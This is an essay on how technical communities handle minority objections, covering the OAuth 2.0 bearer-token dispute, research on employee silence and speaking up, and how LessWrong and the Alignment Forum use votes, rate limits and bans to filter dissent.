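# How technical safety communities handle dissent, and what suppressing it costs

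## The path of a minority technical objection

People who write Internet protocols, maintain shared software or try to make AI systems safe have to settle technical questions as groups, and they seldom all agree. A few members may think that a design is unsafe or a test is misleading, for reasons that others could check. These members are sometimes right, but a group that never stops arguing with them can't finish its work. Economists and organisational researchers have studied this kind of dissent for decades, and technical communities have left an unusually full record of it because much of their arguing happens on public mailing lists.

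### An argument about tokens

One of those lists belongs to the group that wrote OAuth 2.0 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the Internet's core protocols. OAuth lets an application act for a user at another service, for example to read a calendar, without learning the user's password. The service gives the application an access token, a string of characters to send with each request. Under the first version of OAuth, applications normally also signed their requests with a cryptographic key. The second version dropped the signatures and relied on TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. Its tokens were "bearer" tokens, meaning that anyone who got hold of one could use it.

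Eran Hammer-Lahav (2010), the editor of the draft, thought this was a mistake. In July 2010 he told the list that a bearer token had all the problems of a password. It could leak, attackers could phish for it, and whoever held it had full access. He expected phishing to start in earnest once OAuth gained "discovery", which lets applications automatically find out which servers to talk to. "I have lost that battle," he wrote, and all he could still do was use his position as editor to add a warning to the text.

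Yaron Goland, an engineer working on discovery for OAuth 2.0, answered Hammer-Lahav in *Bearer Tokens, Discovery and OAuth 2.0* (2010). Goland argued that extensions to the protocol could deal with the danger, and he credited one of Hammer-Lahav's articles with exposing a flaw in his own proposal. On the list that September, he also outlined a fix for the riskier cases. The application would put its token in a message addressed to one server and sign the message with a key, so that a server that received the token by mistake could not reuse it elsewhere.

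Goland's longer reply, *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, went through the threats one at a time. A thief can do little with a stolen token that is short-lived and names the server it is meant for. If a developer mistypes a server's address, a well-built system will refuse to issue a token for it. The signatures in OAuth 1.0 also protected against less than people supposed. If a developer had switched off the check that a server is genuine, an attacker in the middle of the connection could still read everything and rewrite the server's responses. Preventing that would mean more or less reinventing TLS in another layer, and Goland had not seen a use that justified the work.

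In June 2012 the editor, by then writing as Eran Hammer, resigned, withdrew his name from the specification and left the group. Hammer (2012) blamed "death by a thousand cuts" rather than any single incident. He predicted "major security failures in the next couple of years", according to excerpts from his post that Melvin Carvalho (2012) forwarded to another standards list. Hannes Tschofenig (2012), one of the group's chairs, wrote that an editor had stepped down because the group disagreed with him about a security decision, as happens in other groups. He said that outsiders, most of whom had not taken part, then used Hammer's blog post to bash the IETF as a whole.

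Later events seem to vindicate both Hammer and Goland in part, so it is hard to say who was right. OAuth 2.0 became the standard way to protect programming interfaces. But Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (January 2025), advised servers to bind each token to its sender, so that a stolen one is useless to anyone else. One method for this, set out in the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (2023), looks closer to Goland's sketch than to the old signatures. In August 2025, hackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft, the company behind the Drift chatbot, to take large amounts of data from Salesforce customers (Krebs on Security, 2025). According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected. Hammer had warned of this kind of harm, though it came thirteen years after his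 forecast rather than two. Binding the tokens would have helped only if the attackers had failed to get the keys as well.

### Where an objection can stop

Most objections that get anywhere pass through the same steps as Hammer's, and each step can be the last.

1. Someone notices a flaw. Often nobody does, because the people who could see it are outside the group or have no time to look.
2. That person speaks. Many don't. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, gave a name to the widespread withholding of concerns inside organisations.
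3. The group lets the person be heard. A moderator can block the message, a manager can keep a memo from going further up, or the message can go out and get no reply at all.
4. Someone with authority rules on it. A chair, maintainer or executive may rule without touching the stated reason, or may answer a weaker version of it.
5. The objector accepts the ruling or leaves. Either can end the matter, since those who stay may stop raising it and those who go take their knowledge with them.
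6. Events show who was right. They may do so too late to matter, or so ambiguously that both camps feel confirmed. Quite often nobody goes back to check.

Hammer's objection got through all six. He had probably the best seat in the group from which to make it, and he still lost.

### Objections, grievances and suppression

A minority technical objection is a claim, held by few in a group, that a technical decision is wrong for a stated reason that could be checked. One such reason is "A thief can use a stolen bearer token", which Goland agreed was "absolutely true". He and Hammer disagreed partly about how much damage a thief could do with a short-lived token, which is a factual question, and partly about what protection is worth. Goland put the second question under the heading "Security is insurance, please don't buy more than you need". That question is about values, so no experiment can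 settle it, and people on both sides can be right about all the facts.

A personal grievance is a complaint about how the group has treated someone. Disruptive conduct is behavior that stops others from working, such as insulting people or repeatedly posting the same argument, and a person can behave this way while making a sound claim. One message can combine several of these. Hammer's resignation post contained a checkable statement about tokens and also called the affair "the biggest professional disappointment of my career". Mixed messages cause a good deal of the trouble in this field. A chair annoyed by someone's tone can easily use it as an excuse to skip the one sentence that needed an answer, and an objector whose technical point has failed can just as easily complain that nobody listened.

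Groups handle disruption through moderation, the rules and actions that limit who may post in a forum, what they may post, and how visibly or quickly. In February 2026, the IETF replaced two older moderation rules with a single policy, in which it created a moderator team and promised participants "kindness and grace, but not endless patience" (IETF, 2026). Moderation need not affect anyone's technical argument, but when it does, it becomes a form of suppression.

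Suppression here means anything that stops an objection from being voiced, heard or answered on its merits, whether or not anyone intends it, so the term does not imply blame. On a mailing list with hundreds of messages a week, for example, an objection can be suppressed because the one person able to judge it never opens the message.

An objector is overruled, rather than suppressed, when someone with the authority to decide addresses the stated reason for the objection, gives a reason in return and decides the other way. Later events can show that the decision was bad without showing that anyone suppressed the objector, but later accounts often confuse the two. On the public record, the objector in the OAuth dispute appears to have been overruled. He edited the document, and at least one opponent answered him point by point and changed his own proposal as a result.

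An objector who loses can still appeal or fork the project. An appeal is a formal request for a higher body to review a chair's or moderator's decision. It is useful mainly because it obliges a second person to read the objection. A fork is a copy of a project that other people develop separately, usually after a disagreement. Forks are most common in software, where a licence may allow anyone to reuse the code.

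### Voice, exit and loyalty

The standard terms for the choice between staying and leaving come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organisation, or customers of a failing firm, can use voice (complaining from within) or exit (leaving). When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but have to guess what. Complaints can identify the problem, but making them takes effort and may achieve nothing.

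Hirschman noticed that easy exit can reduce the pressure on an organisation to improve. His example was the Nigerian railway, which kept running badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service noticed the decline first and had the most reason to switch. Those who stayed complained less, and public money covered the lost revenue, so the railway's managers felt little pressure. The same can happen to a technical group. If the members with the highest standards can leave easily, they go early, and the average objection inside the group gets weaker without anyone suppressing dissent.

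A loyal member puts up with a bad decision for longer before leaving, and spends that time trying to reverse it. *Effective Voice* (2020) quotes Hirschman as saying that loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice". But leaving must still be possible, because a complaint from someone who could never leave is easy to ignore.

In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo tested Hirschman's theory on complaints about local telephone service. Their model left open whether complaints should rise or fall with competition, but their data gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture about the link. Unlike a telephone subscriber, who can escape bad service by switching companies, an engineer who quits a standards group still has to use the standard. Hammer made this point when he called OAuth 2.0 a "hated protocol you are stuck with". Hirschman also saw that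 nobody can completely leave a public good, which gives people a reason to stay and fight.

*Effective Voice*, a study of online communities, distinguishes affective voice, which expresses what a member feels, from effective voice, which comes with some mechanism for changing the outcome. On this reading, Hirschman mostly described affective voice, since a company's customers usually have no such mechanism. A forum where anybody may post criticism but nobody has to answer it offers plenty of affective voice and very little effective voice. A right of appeal is effective voice, and so, in a small way, was the editor's power to put a warning into the OAuth draft.

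### Four settings

Standards bodies write specifications that competing companies then follow. The IETF does this for Internet protocols by rough consensus, which means a chair judges, without a vote, whether the group has addressed the objections. For AI, the main bodies include a joint committee of the international organisations ISO and IEC, and a European committee whose standards are meant to support the EU's AI Act. Participants mostly work for companies with a stake in the result.

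Open-source projects publish their code under licences that let anyone use, change and copy it. A founder, a few maintainers or an elected council decides which changes go in. Arguments over changes are usually public and often about a specific piece of code, so many objections are easy to check.

Safety researchers at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may object to how their employer trains, tests or releases a model. Executives make those decisions, and a board oversees them. Most of the argument happens in private, and an objection may rest on evidence that only employees can see.

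Online forums for AI safety research, mainly LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, publish arguments about what advanced AI will do and how to make it safe. Moderators decide who may post, and readers' votes affect what other readers see. Discussion of an argument usually ends without anyone declaring it refuted.

| Setting | Who decides | What leaving costs | When events show who was right |
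|---|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | A chair or voting members, subject to appeal | Influence over a specification the leaver may still have to use | Usually years, after wide adoption |
| Open-source projects | Maintainers, a founder or a council | Little for the code, a lot for the users and contributors | Days for a plain bug, years for a design choice |
| AI companies | Executives and the board | Salary, often shares, and access to unreleased models | Weeks for some failures in use, unknown for the gravest risks |
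| AI safety forums | Moderators, and readers through votes | Little except the audience | Often many years, sometimes never |

Each row describes a tendency, with exceptions. The drain of critics that Hirschman described should be worst on the forums, where a disappointed critic can leave and start a blog the same day. Leaving an AI company is expensive, which should keep critics inside for longer but also gives them more to lose by speaking. Where it takes a long time to learn who was right, a group must rely mostly on its members' judgement of the argument and the reputation of the person making it.

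### The two risks

A group that often loses correct objections becomes worse at error correction, which means finding and reversing its own wrong decisions. Endless dispute can also keep a group from finishing work, because it uses up the time of the people who do it. It also weakens cohesion, the members' willingness to stay, cooperate and accept decisions they disagree with.

No chair or moderator can eliminate both risks, because a sound objection and a mistaken one can look much alike when the decision is made. Any rule strict enough to exclude the mistaken objections will also exclude some sound ones. Hammer worked on OAuth 2.0 for three years and through more than two dozen drafts before he quit. Letting any one member block the document until satisfied would have prolonged the work, perhaps indefinitely. Fixing the design afterwards could also disrupt existing systems. Lodderstedt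 and colleagues warned in 2025 that systems adopting the safer practices might stop working with those that had not, but still urged everyone to upgrade.

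## Why people with doubts keep silent

Hammer posted his objection to a public mailing list under his own name. Many people who doubt a technical decision mention the problem only to a colleague, or to nobody, so whoever could change the decision doesn't hear of it. Shyness may explain some of this, but it can't explain why nearly everyone in an organisation would keep quiet about the same problem, which Morrison and Milliken set out to explain in 2000.

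### How a whole organisation goes quiet

In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of their theory, Morrison and Milliken argue that employees' silence starts with managers, who, like most people, find criticism threatening. Managers tend to ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever raised it, and they take it worse from subordinates than from their own bosses. Some also believe, usually without saying so, that employees are selfish and can't be trusted, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

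A manager who thinks this way has little reason to ask the staff anything. Decisions stay at the top, and nobody sets up surveys or other ways for staff to report bad news. If an employee objects to a planned change anyway, the manager assumes the employee feels threatened by it or hasn't understood it. When managers do want opinions, they ask people who probably agree with them.

Employees then discuss the few channels for raising concerns and the chilly responses they see, and conclude together that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. Morrison and Milliken call this shared belief a climate of silence, and they stress that it can be wrong. If someone criticises a plan and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion, colleagues may decide that the criticism was the reason and spread the story, whether or not it is true. After management ignores a few suggestions, people may conclude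 that it ignores all of them.

This process reinforces itself, because employees who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, as their managers expected. Top managers, meanwhile, may mistake the silence for consensus, because the people who could tell them something is wrong have stopped talking.

Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be worst in tall hierarchies and in firms whose top managers have worked together for a long time. This was a theory, and they had little data to test it. A later survey, *Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence*, found that the attitudes of supervisors and top managers, together with opportunities to communicate, predicted how silent employees were. That fits the theory, but the survey could have found the same pattern if silent employees simply judged their managers more harshly.

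Adding channels may not help much either. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of Morrison's 2022 review of 158 papers, reports that employees with better access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but held back things that might disturb group harmony. Nearly all of this research concerns employees and their bosses. An IETF working group has a chair instead of a boss, and anyone can post to its list, so the first half of the model applies poorly there, but the grapevine should work in much the same way.

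### Fear and resignation

In *Employee silence*, Pinder and Harlos (2001) distinguish two kinds of silence, quiescence and acquiescence. Quiescent employees know that something is wrong and could be different, but keep quiet out of fear or anger. Acquiescent employees have come to accept the situation as normal and hardly consider the alternatives.

An engineer who thinks a safety test is misleading but is waiting for a good moment to say so is quiescent. Her colleague has seen the same test used for years and no longer thinks of it as a problem. If the team leader asks for concerns at the next meeting, she may well speak, but he probably won't, because he would first have to start seeing the test as a problem again. Psych Safety's *Employee Silence*, a summary of Pinder and Harlos's chapter, also points out that, by their definition, people who complain are still silent unless the complaint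 reaches someone who could act on it. A team that complains about the test every Friday, but only among colleagues who can't change it, is therefore silent.

Pinder and Harlos wrote about people who had been mistreated, and they had no data. The distinction is still useful for technical groups, because they often ask "Does anyone object?" and that question misses people who no longer think of themselves as objecting.

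### Forty interviews

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. They recruited participants from part-time MBA classes and told them what the study was about. Thirty-four (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Of those 34, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it.

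The 85% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts people who could recall one such occasion, in jobs they had held for four years on average. About half of the sample said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The volunteers may also have had more to say on the subject than other employees. Many of the concerns were not technical. The most common was the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), and others were about pay or careers. The categories closest to a minority technical objection were concerns about how the organisation worked or performed (35%) and disagreements with its policies and decisions (22.5%). A man at a non-profit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

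The interviewees gave these reasons for keeping quiet, often several each:

| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a promotion | 22.5% |
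| Speaking might hurt someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

More people mentioned a fear of being labeled or of damaging relationships than a fear of punishment. Milliken and colleagues speculated that people fear being labeled a "troublemaker" because coworkers would trust them less and leave them out of discussions, making it harder to get cooperation. Their work would then suffer, which would seem to confirm the label. This could happen even without a vindictive boss. A volunteer on a software project who needs other people to review her code faces much the same risk.

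### Beliefs that nobody tests

Some people keep quiet without ever weighing the risk. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. Their first study used interviews from a large corporation. Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that they spoke to more than 230 employees at every level of a multinational high-tech company. They then used a survey to test whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs, and in two further studies they developed questionnaires to measure five of them.

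One of the five beliefs is that nobody should raise a problem without proof or a clear solution. Another is that bosses feel they own the current way of doing things, and so take criticism of it as an attack. A third is that speaking up damages careers. People who hold such beliefs don't necessarily feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson wrote that speaking can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*). Employees even withheld ideas for improvements, which a boss might have welcomed. The beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for the usual explanations, such as personality and working conditions.

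These beliefs last because people rarely check them. Detert and Edmondson thought people learn them from parents, teachers and coaches, then carry them into workplaces where they may be false. Knoll, Neves and colleagues explain in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that employees can often state such a belief when asked but don't notice it guiding them. Someone who keeps quiet also never learns how the boss would have reacted.

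Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and found that members of a team tended to share these beliefs. The shared beliefs helped explain people's motives for silence even after accounting for how open their managers seemed. The survey couldn't track how the beliefs developed. But if the pattern is right, a new chair who sincerely welcomes criticism may get very little of it for a while, because members learned under someone else when to keep quiet.

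### Errors reported and errors made

Edmondson, best known for her work on psychological safety, describes it as a climate in which speaking up is "enabled and expected". The work came out of research on hospital nursing teams, in which the better-led teams unexpectedly reported more errors. Her explanation was that nurses on those teams felt able to talk about errors, while nurses on less effective teams kept quiet about the ones they saw.

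The number of errors reported is the number made multiplied by the share reported. Suppose a good hospital team makes 10 errors in a month and reports 8, while a bad one makes 20 and reports 5. A director who looked only at the reports would reward the bad team. A software project that judges itself by its number of open security reports has the same problem, as does an AI company that counts the concerns its staff have raised.

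This study could not prove that good leadership causes candour. Nurses who already trust each other may rate their leader more highly, and better teams may get harder cases and so make more mistakes. Edmondson also doesn't think psychological safety is enough, because a team that has it but keeps low standards is pleasant to work in and learns little.

Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. According to NYU Stern, they concluded that people who feel they have little power relative to others are more likely to withhold what they know. An experiment can show cause and effect in a way a survey can't, though laboratory participants have no career at stake.

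### What the large surveys can show

Hundreds of surveys have followed. In 2022, Hao and colleagues published a meta-analysis of employee silence, pooling results from earlier studies that covered 168 samples and 63,134 employees. Most of these results were correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Silence and burnout had a correlation of 0.40. Silence was also closely linked to low psychological safety, whereas speaking up was more closely linked to autonomy at work.

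*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 84 studies with 34,975 participants. Burnout had a correlation of 0.43 with silence and −0.28 with voice. Differences in silence statistically account for just under a fifth of the variation in burnout (0.43 squared).

If silence were simply the absence of speaking up, the correlation between the two would be close to −1, but a meta-analysis by Sherf and colleagues put it at −0.15. People apparently speak freely about some things while withholding others. The meta-analysis also found that speaking up depends most on whether people expect to make a difference, and silence on whether they feel safe. A busy mailing list is therefore weak evidence that nobody on it is hiding a serious worry.

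These correlations rest heavily on self-report, with the same person often rating their own silence, their exhaustion and their boss. Someone having a miserable month may give gloomy answers to all three, which raises the correlation even if none of them caused another. Exhaustion may also cause silence, since exhausted people have less energy for arguments. Lainidi and colleagues suggested that reducing silence would do more for burnout than increasing voice, but silence's larger correlation with burnout doesn't establish that. Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, cites a study that followed employees over time and linked silence from fear or resignation to later burnout. This is some evidence that the silence came first, but a common cause, such as a bullying boss, could still explain both.

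The research has a bigger gap for technical decisions. Burnout harms the employee, but it doesn't show whether the concern they withheld was correct or whether hearing it would have changed the decision. Peng (2026) still found the research too fragmented for evidence to accumulate easily.

### The speaker's choice

Milliken and colleagues compared the decision to stay silent to a calculation of expected costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a person speaks if

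p × b > c

where p is the chance that speaking will change the decision, b is the benefit to the speaker if it does, and c is the personal cost of speaking. An interviewee who said "why bother" had a low p. One who feared becoming an outcast had a high c.

People deciding whether to voice a doubt don't count the benefit to everyone else. Say an engineer finds a flaw in a protocol that will cost each of its ten million users, including her, $10. Fixing it is worth $100 million to the users as a group but only $10 to her. If her message has a 10% chance of changing the decision, her expected gain from sending it is $1. Writing it up would take an afternoon and annoy two people whose help she needs, which she counts as a $500 loss. She keeps quiet, and the public loses an expected $10 million. With twenty million users, the public's expected loss would double, but her expected gain would still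 be $1.

Of course, most engineers care at least a little about other people. If she gives each dollar of the public benefit B a weight w, compared with a dollar of her own, she will speak when

p × (b + wB) > c

With the numbers above, w has to be only about one twenty-thousandth. That takes very little altruism, so selfishness alone can't fully explain silence in cases like this. But people's concern seldom grows in proportion to the number of strangers affected, and she has to be fairly sure of the $100 million before it outweighs the certainty of irritating a colleague. Doubt about her own judgement also lowers p, since others are less likely to act on an objection that turns out to be wrong.

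The problem gets worse when several people know about the flaw. Strictly, p is the difference that *her* message would make, and if five colleagues have seen the same flaw, each can hope that another will raise it. Most of the silent interviewees in 2003 were in roughly this position.

The formula leaves out rewards that don't depend on winning. Hammer objected to bearer tokens even though he told the OAuth list that he had already lost that battle, which puts his p close to zero. He presumably wanted his warning on record. Speaking up can also improve a person's reputation even when the objection fails, although this depends on the audience. Burris, McClean and colleagues (2022) found in *The Agency to Implement Voice* that the link between speaking up and a person's own performance changes with the rank and competence of the person they speak to.

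### Ten people with doubts

The risk of speaking up also depends on who has already spoken. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter analyzed this problem in a crowd deciding whether to riot. The economist Timur Kuran later used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions come as a surprise: people hide their opinion of a government until enough others have revealed theirs. People in a design meeting can hide their doubts for the same reason.

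Suppose ten engineers all doubt a design. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before he or she will. Ann's is 0, Ben's is 1, Carla's is 2, and so on up to Jo, whose threshold is 9. Ann speaks first, then Ben, then Carla, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If Ben's threshold rises from 1 to 2, Ann still speaks, but Ben and Carla each wait for a second person to speak, and everyone else waits for even more. The chair hears only one complaint from a room of ten.

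More generally, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. Once n people have spoken, no one else joins in if F(n) = n, because everyone willing to speak at that point already has. In the original group, F(n) = n + 1 for every n from 0 to 9, so one more person is always ready to speak. After Ben's change, F(1) = 1, so no one speaks after Ann.

The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6. A researcher who surveyed both groups about their willingness to speak would find almost no difference, yet everyone in one group objects, while in the other only Ann does, and she looks like a crank. An equally small change would reverse the result. If a visitor backs Ann, two people have spoken, so Ben and Carla join them, and the rest follow. Morrison and Milliken recommended letting employees speak up anonymously, and in this example an anonymous poll would reveal all ten doubts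 at once.

A threshold follows from the speaker's choice once other people's objections are included. Each extra objector makes it harder to single anyone out as the troublemaker, which lowers c, and may make the chair take the matter more seriously, which raises p. Ben speaks once p × b exceeds c. All ten engineers hide their doubts but keep them, unlike people in an informational cascade, who change their own judgement because of what others seem to think.

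Real thresholds are hard to observe, and one can invent a set to fit almost any outcome afterward. Some people may also lose interest in speaking once five others have made the point. Pinder and Harlos saw a similar pattern in the Canadian military in 1998, when a wave of harassment and assault allegations followed the first published accounts. Those accounts made it harder to believe that any one complainant was an isolated case. Pinder and Harlos offered this as an illustration and did not use it to test the idea.

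### When silence is the right choice

A chair might reply that most of this silence does no harm, because many doubts are mistaken and many others are trivial. Someone who thinks a doubt over and drops it saves everyone else from having to consider it. Knoll, who writes mostly about the damage silence does, accepts that efficient decisions require leaving things out. Pinder and Harlos thought that a group that complained constantly would also work badly, and wanted research into the best level of silence.

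The evidence can't refute this, because the interviewers and survey researchers did not check whether the withheld concerns were right. The hospital research comes closest to doing so, since an error that a nurse has seen is usually real. The famous cases are a poor guide to how often silence is harmful. People study the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia because they were disasters, and no comparable literature covers engineers who kept a mistaken worry to themselves.

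There is better evidence on whether people mostly withhold mistaken concerns, and it gives little reason to think they do. People hold back because they feel powerless, fear a label or believe that criticism is bad manners, and none of these has much to do with whether their concerns are correct. Edmondson notes that confidence in an idea doesn't always match its quality, and cites research by Enno Siemsen and colleagues, who found that psychological safety helps people speak up when they lack confidence. Status also biases how listeners respond. According to Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's review, supervisors gave high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees did it more often.

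Newcomers may keep silent because they are inexperienced. Some of this reticence is useful, since they are probably wrong more often. The rule against raising a problem without proof also prevents many bad guesses, but it prevents early warnings too, because proving that a security flaw exists or a model is dangerous may take months of work that nobody will do until someone raises the problem.

Suppose that a group's members keep 50 concerns to themselves, that five of them are correct, and that each takes an hour to check. Checking all 50 takes 50 hours, which is worthwhile if each correct concern saves more than ten. Catching a flaw in a widely used protocol would easily save that much time, unlike catching a badly named variable. Both the 10% share of correct concerns and the hour per check are invented. A maintainer who has spent years reading bug reports may be able to estimate both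 for that project, but the research on silence provides neither figure.

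## How AI safety forums filter dissenting arguments

Someone who posts an objection on a public forum has overcome the silence that Morrison and Milliken described, but other people still have to see the post. On AI safety forums, readers' votes, automatic rules and a handful of moderators determine how prominent an argument is and how often its author can repeat it.

LessWrong is the best known of these forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009 as a site about human reasoning. According to the site's FAQ, many readers also cared about AI because Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A team led by Oliver Habryka later rebuilt the site and also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller venue for technical research.

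### Votes and visibility

LessWrong asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of. The votes on a member's posts and comments add up to their karma, and members with more karma get stronger votes. According to LessWrong's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a member with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth one point from a newcomer, 10 from a member with 25,000 karma and 16 from a member with 500,000.

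One member with 25,000 karma can use a strong vote to cancel ten newcomers' ordinary upvotes or downvotes on an argument. This weighting protects the site when a crowd of new users arrives, which seems to have been part of its purpose. It helps a correct but unpopular argument only if veterans are better judges of the question than newcomers. Karma is weak evidence of that, because people also earn it by writing a lot and by pleasing earlier voters.

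LessWrong's front page ranks posts by score and age, using the same formula as the technology site Hacker News, so early votes strongly affect how many people see a post. An objection that takes a week to check may be proved right only after most readers have moved on. Posts about the community or the site usually count as "personal" and don't appear on the front page by default. A complaint about the people who run the field therefore starts with a smaller audience than a technical objection about how training works.

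*Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a post by a member of the site's team, argues that readers don't simply punish disagreement. It says that well-written contrarian posts usually get many upvotes, while poor ones get downvotes. For a long time, the site's most upvoted post was Holden Karnofsky's critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. But the team member's post also says that poor writing that agrees with the consensus usually gets mild upvotes, so dissenters have to write better than others to avoid downvotes. Karnofsky was also already well known, so the votes on his critique are weak evidence of how the site would treat the same argument from a stranger.

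### Rate limits

Low scores also restrict how often a person can write. Under the rules of January 2025, users with less than 5 karma can make three comments a day and two posts a week. Below zero, the limits fall to one comment a day and one post a fortnight. Other limits depend on the user's last 20 posts and comments. If their combined score drops to −1, with at least three people downvoting, the user can make one comment an hour. At −5, with four downvoters, the limit is one a day.

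Requiring a minimum number of downvoters doesn't fully prevent one angry person from silencing another. Suppose a user's last 19 comments have a combined score of 3, and three people have downvoted at least one of them. The user then makes a correct technical point, and a member with 5,000 karma strongly downvotes it, subtracting 8 points. The total is now −5 with four downvoters, and the user must wait a day to explain the point further.

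In the comments on *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a rate-limited user pointed out that people who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when readers mostly like their work, so one strong vote can trigger a rate limit. The designer of the limits agreed, and also admitted to having no good solution for technical comments that few readers can judge. Some of these comments come from experts and others from confused people who sound like experts, and too many of the latter drive the experts away. The user advised against stating true things that readers didn't already know, which may well help people keep their posting rights but is bad for the forum.

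A rate-limited user can at least try again the next day, so the limits delay a correct argument more than they stop it, although a reply that arrives a week late often goes unread.

### Authors who moderate their critics

Since 2018, authors with enough karma have been able to delete comments on their own posts and ban particular people from commenting there. The announcement, *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, offered three styles of moderation. The strictest, "Reign of Terror", lets an author delete anything annoying. Habryka wanted good authors to feel safe posting. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky would cross-post his work only if he could delete comments, and that this was "definitely a big consideration".

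In the discussion that followed, a user named Said Achmiz asked for a public log of moderation actions, and the team later built one. The power itself stayed controversial. Years later, one critic wrote that it relies too much on people's rationality, because authors must judge their critics when they themselves are most likely to be biased. A moderator replied that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which more people may see than a comment deep in a thread. Another moderator was less sure and worried that bans did suppress criticism.

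Both have a point, but a separate post doesn't appear under the argument it corrects. Someone who finds the original through a search engine a year later will probably see the error and miss the correction. Achmiz proposed an "ignore" button instead, which would hide a critic's comments from the author but leave them visible to everyone else. Ben Pace, a moderator, objected that this would be like a group conversation in which one person pretends not to hear another.

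### Admission to the Alignment Forum

Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only 50 to 100 members can post there without review, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. Everyone else's work goes into a review queue. The forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. Meanwhile, the work appears on LessWrong regardless of the decision.

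Any member of the Alignment Forum can promote an outsider's post or comment to it, so an unpopular argument needs only one sponsor, but the outsider does have to know somebody. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) described applying for membership twice in 2020 and never getting an answer. The student couldn't reply to comments on a post that listed them as an author, and had to rely on a co-author's account. Someone replied in the same discussion that the team invites only people it trusts and that members act more like curators than authors. That is a reasonable way to choose curators, but it also means that members mostly choose among arguments from people they already take seriously.

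### The Achmiz case

Rate limits and author bans still let a critic write somewhere on the site, but a site-wide ban does not. LessWrong's most disputed site-wide ban was of Achmiz, who had commented there since 2010. He asked authors for definitions and examples, seldom accepted the first answer, and almost never softened his criticism. He also maintained GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong, and an online edition of Yudkowsky's essays.

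Moderators tried for about eight years to change how he commented. In *Banning Said Achmiz*, Habryka (2025) lists the main attempts:

- An early warning told him to change or face a ban. He said he would rather leave than change, then did neither, and nobody banned him.
- In 2018, Pace issued an official warning. Another would have brought a one-month suspension.
- Around New Year, six years before the ban, Habryka wrote some 40 comments arguing with him about his style.
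- In 2023, after a long fight between Achmiz and the writer Duncan Sabien, the moderator Raymond Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months.
- In the summer of 2025, an author banned him from commenting on his posts. Achmiz and others called the author a coward, and another enormous argument followed.

Four of these threads totaled roughly 192,000 words, longer than most novels. During the 2023 dispute, Arnold wrote that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable, that Achmiz followed explicit rules, and that it was useful to have someone so resistant to fads. But the moderators couldn't write a rule that captured what bothered them.

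On 22 August 2025, Habryka banned him for three years. In explaining the ban, Habryka guessed that a critical comment takes about a fifth as long to write as a satisfactory answer. He argued that a critic who keeps asking pointed questions can therefore exhaust any author, however good the post, and compared this to flooding a website with requests until it stops working. In his account, the critic can leave at any time, but an author who stops replying looks beaten. Few readers vote that deep in a thread, so the votes of a small group of regulars can also make the author seem unpopular. Eventually the author gives up and may never post again.

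Habryka thought Achmiz also made his criticism hard to answer by keeping the judgement implicit. If an author objected to being called ignorant, Achmiz could say that he had only asked a question. Habryka argued that such behaviour deserves a heavier penalty because moderators rarely catch it. To deter an offence, the penalty must be larger than the gain divided by the chance of being caught, so an offence with a one-in-ten chance of being caught needs a penalty more than ten times the gain.

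That formula does not account for innocent people. Moderators who punish hints and tone will sometimes punish someone who was sincerely asking a question, and a heavier penalty makes each such mistake worse. When a reader raised this, Habryka agreed that the threshold should take it into account.

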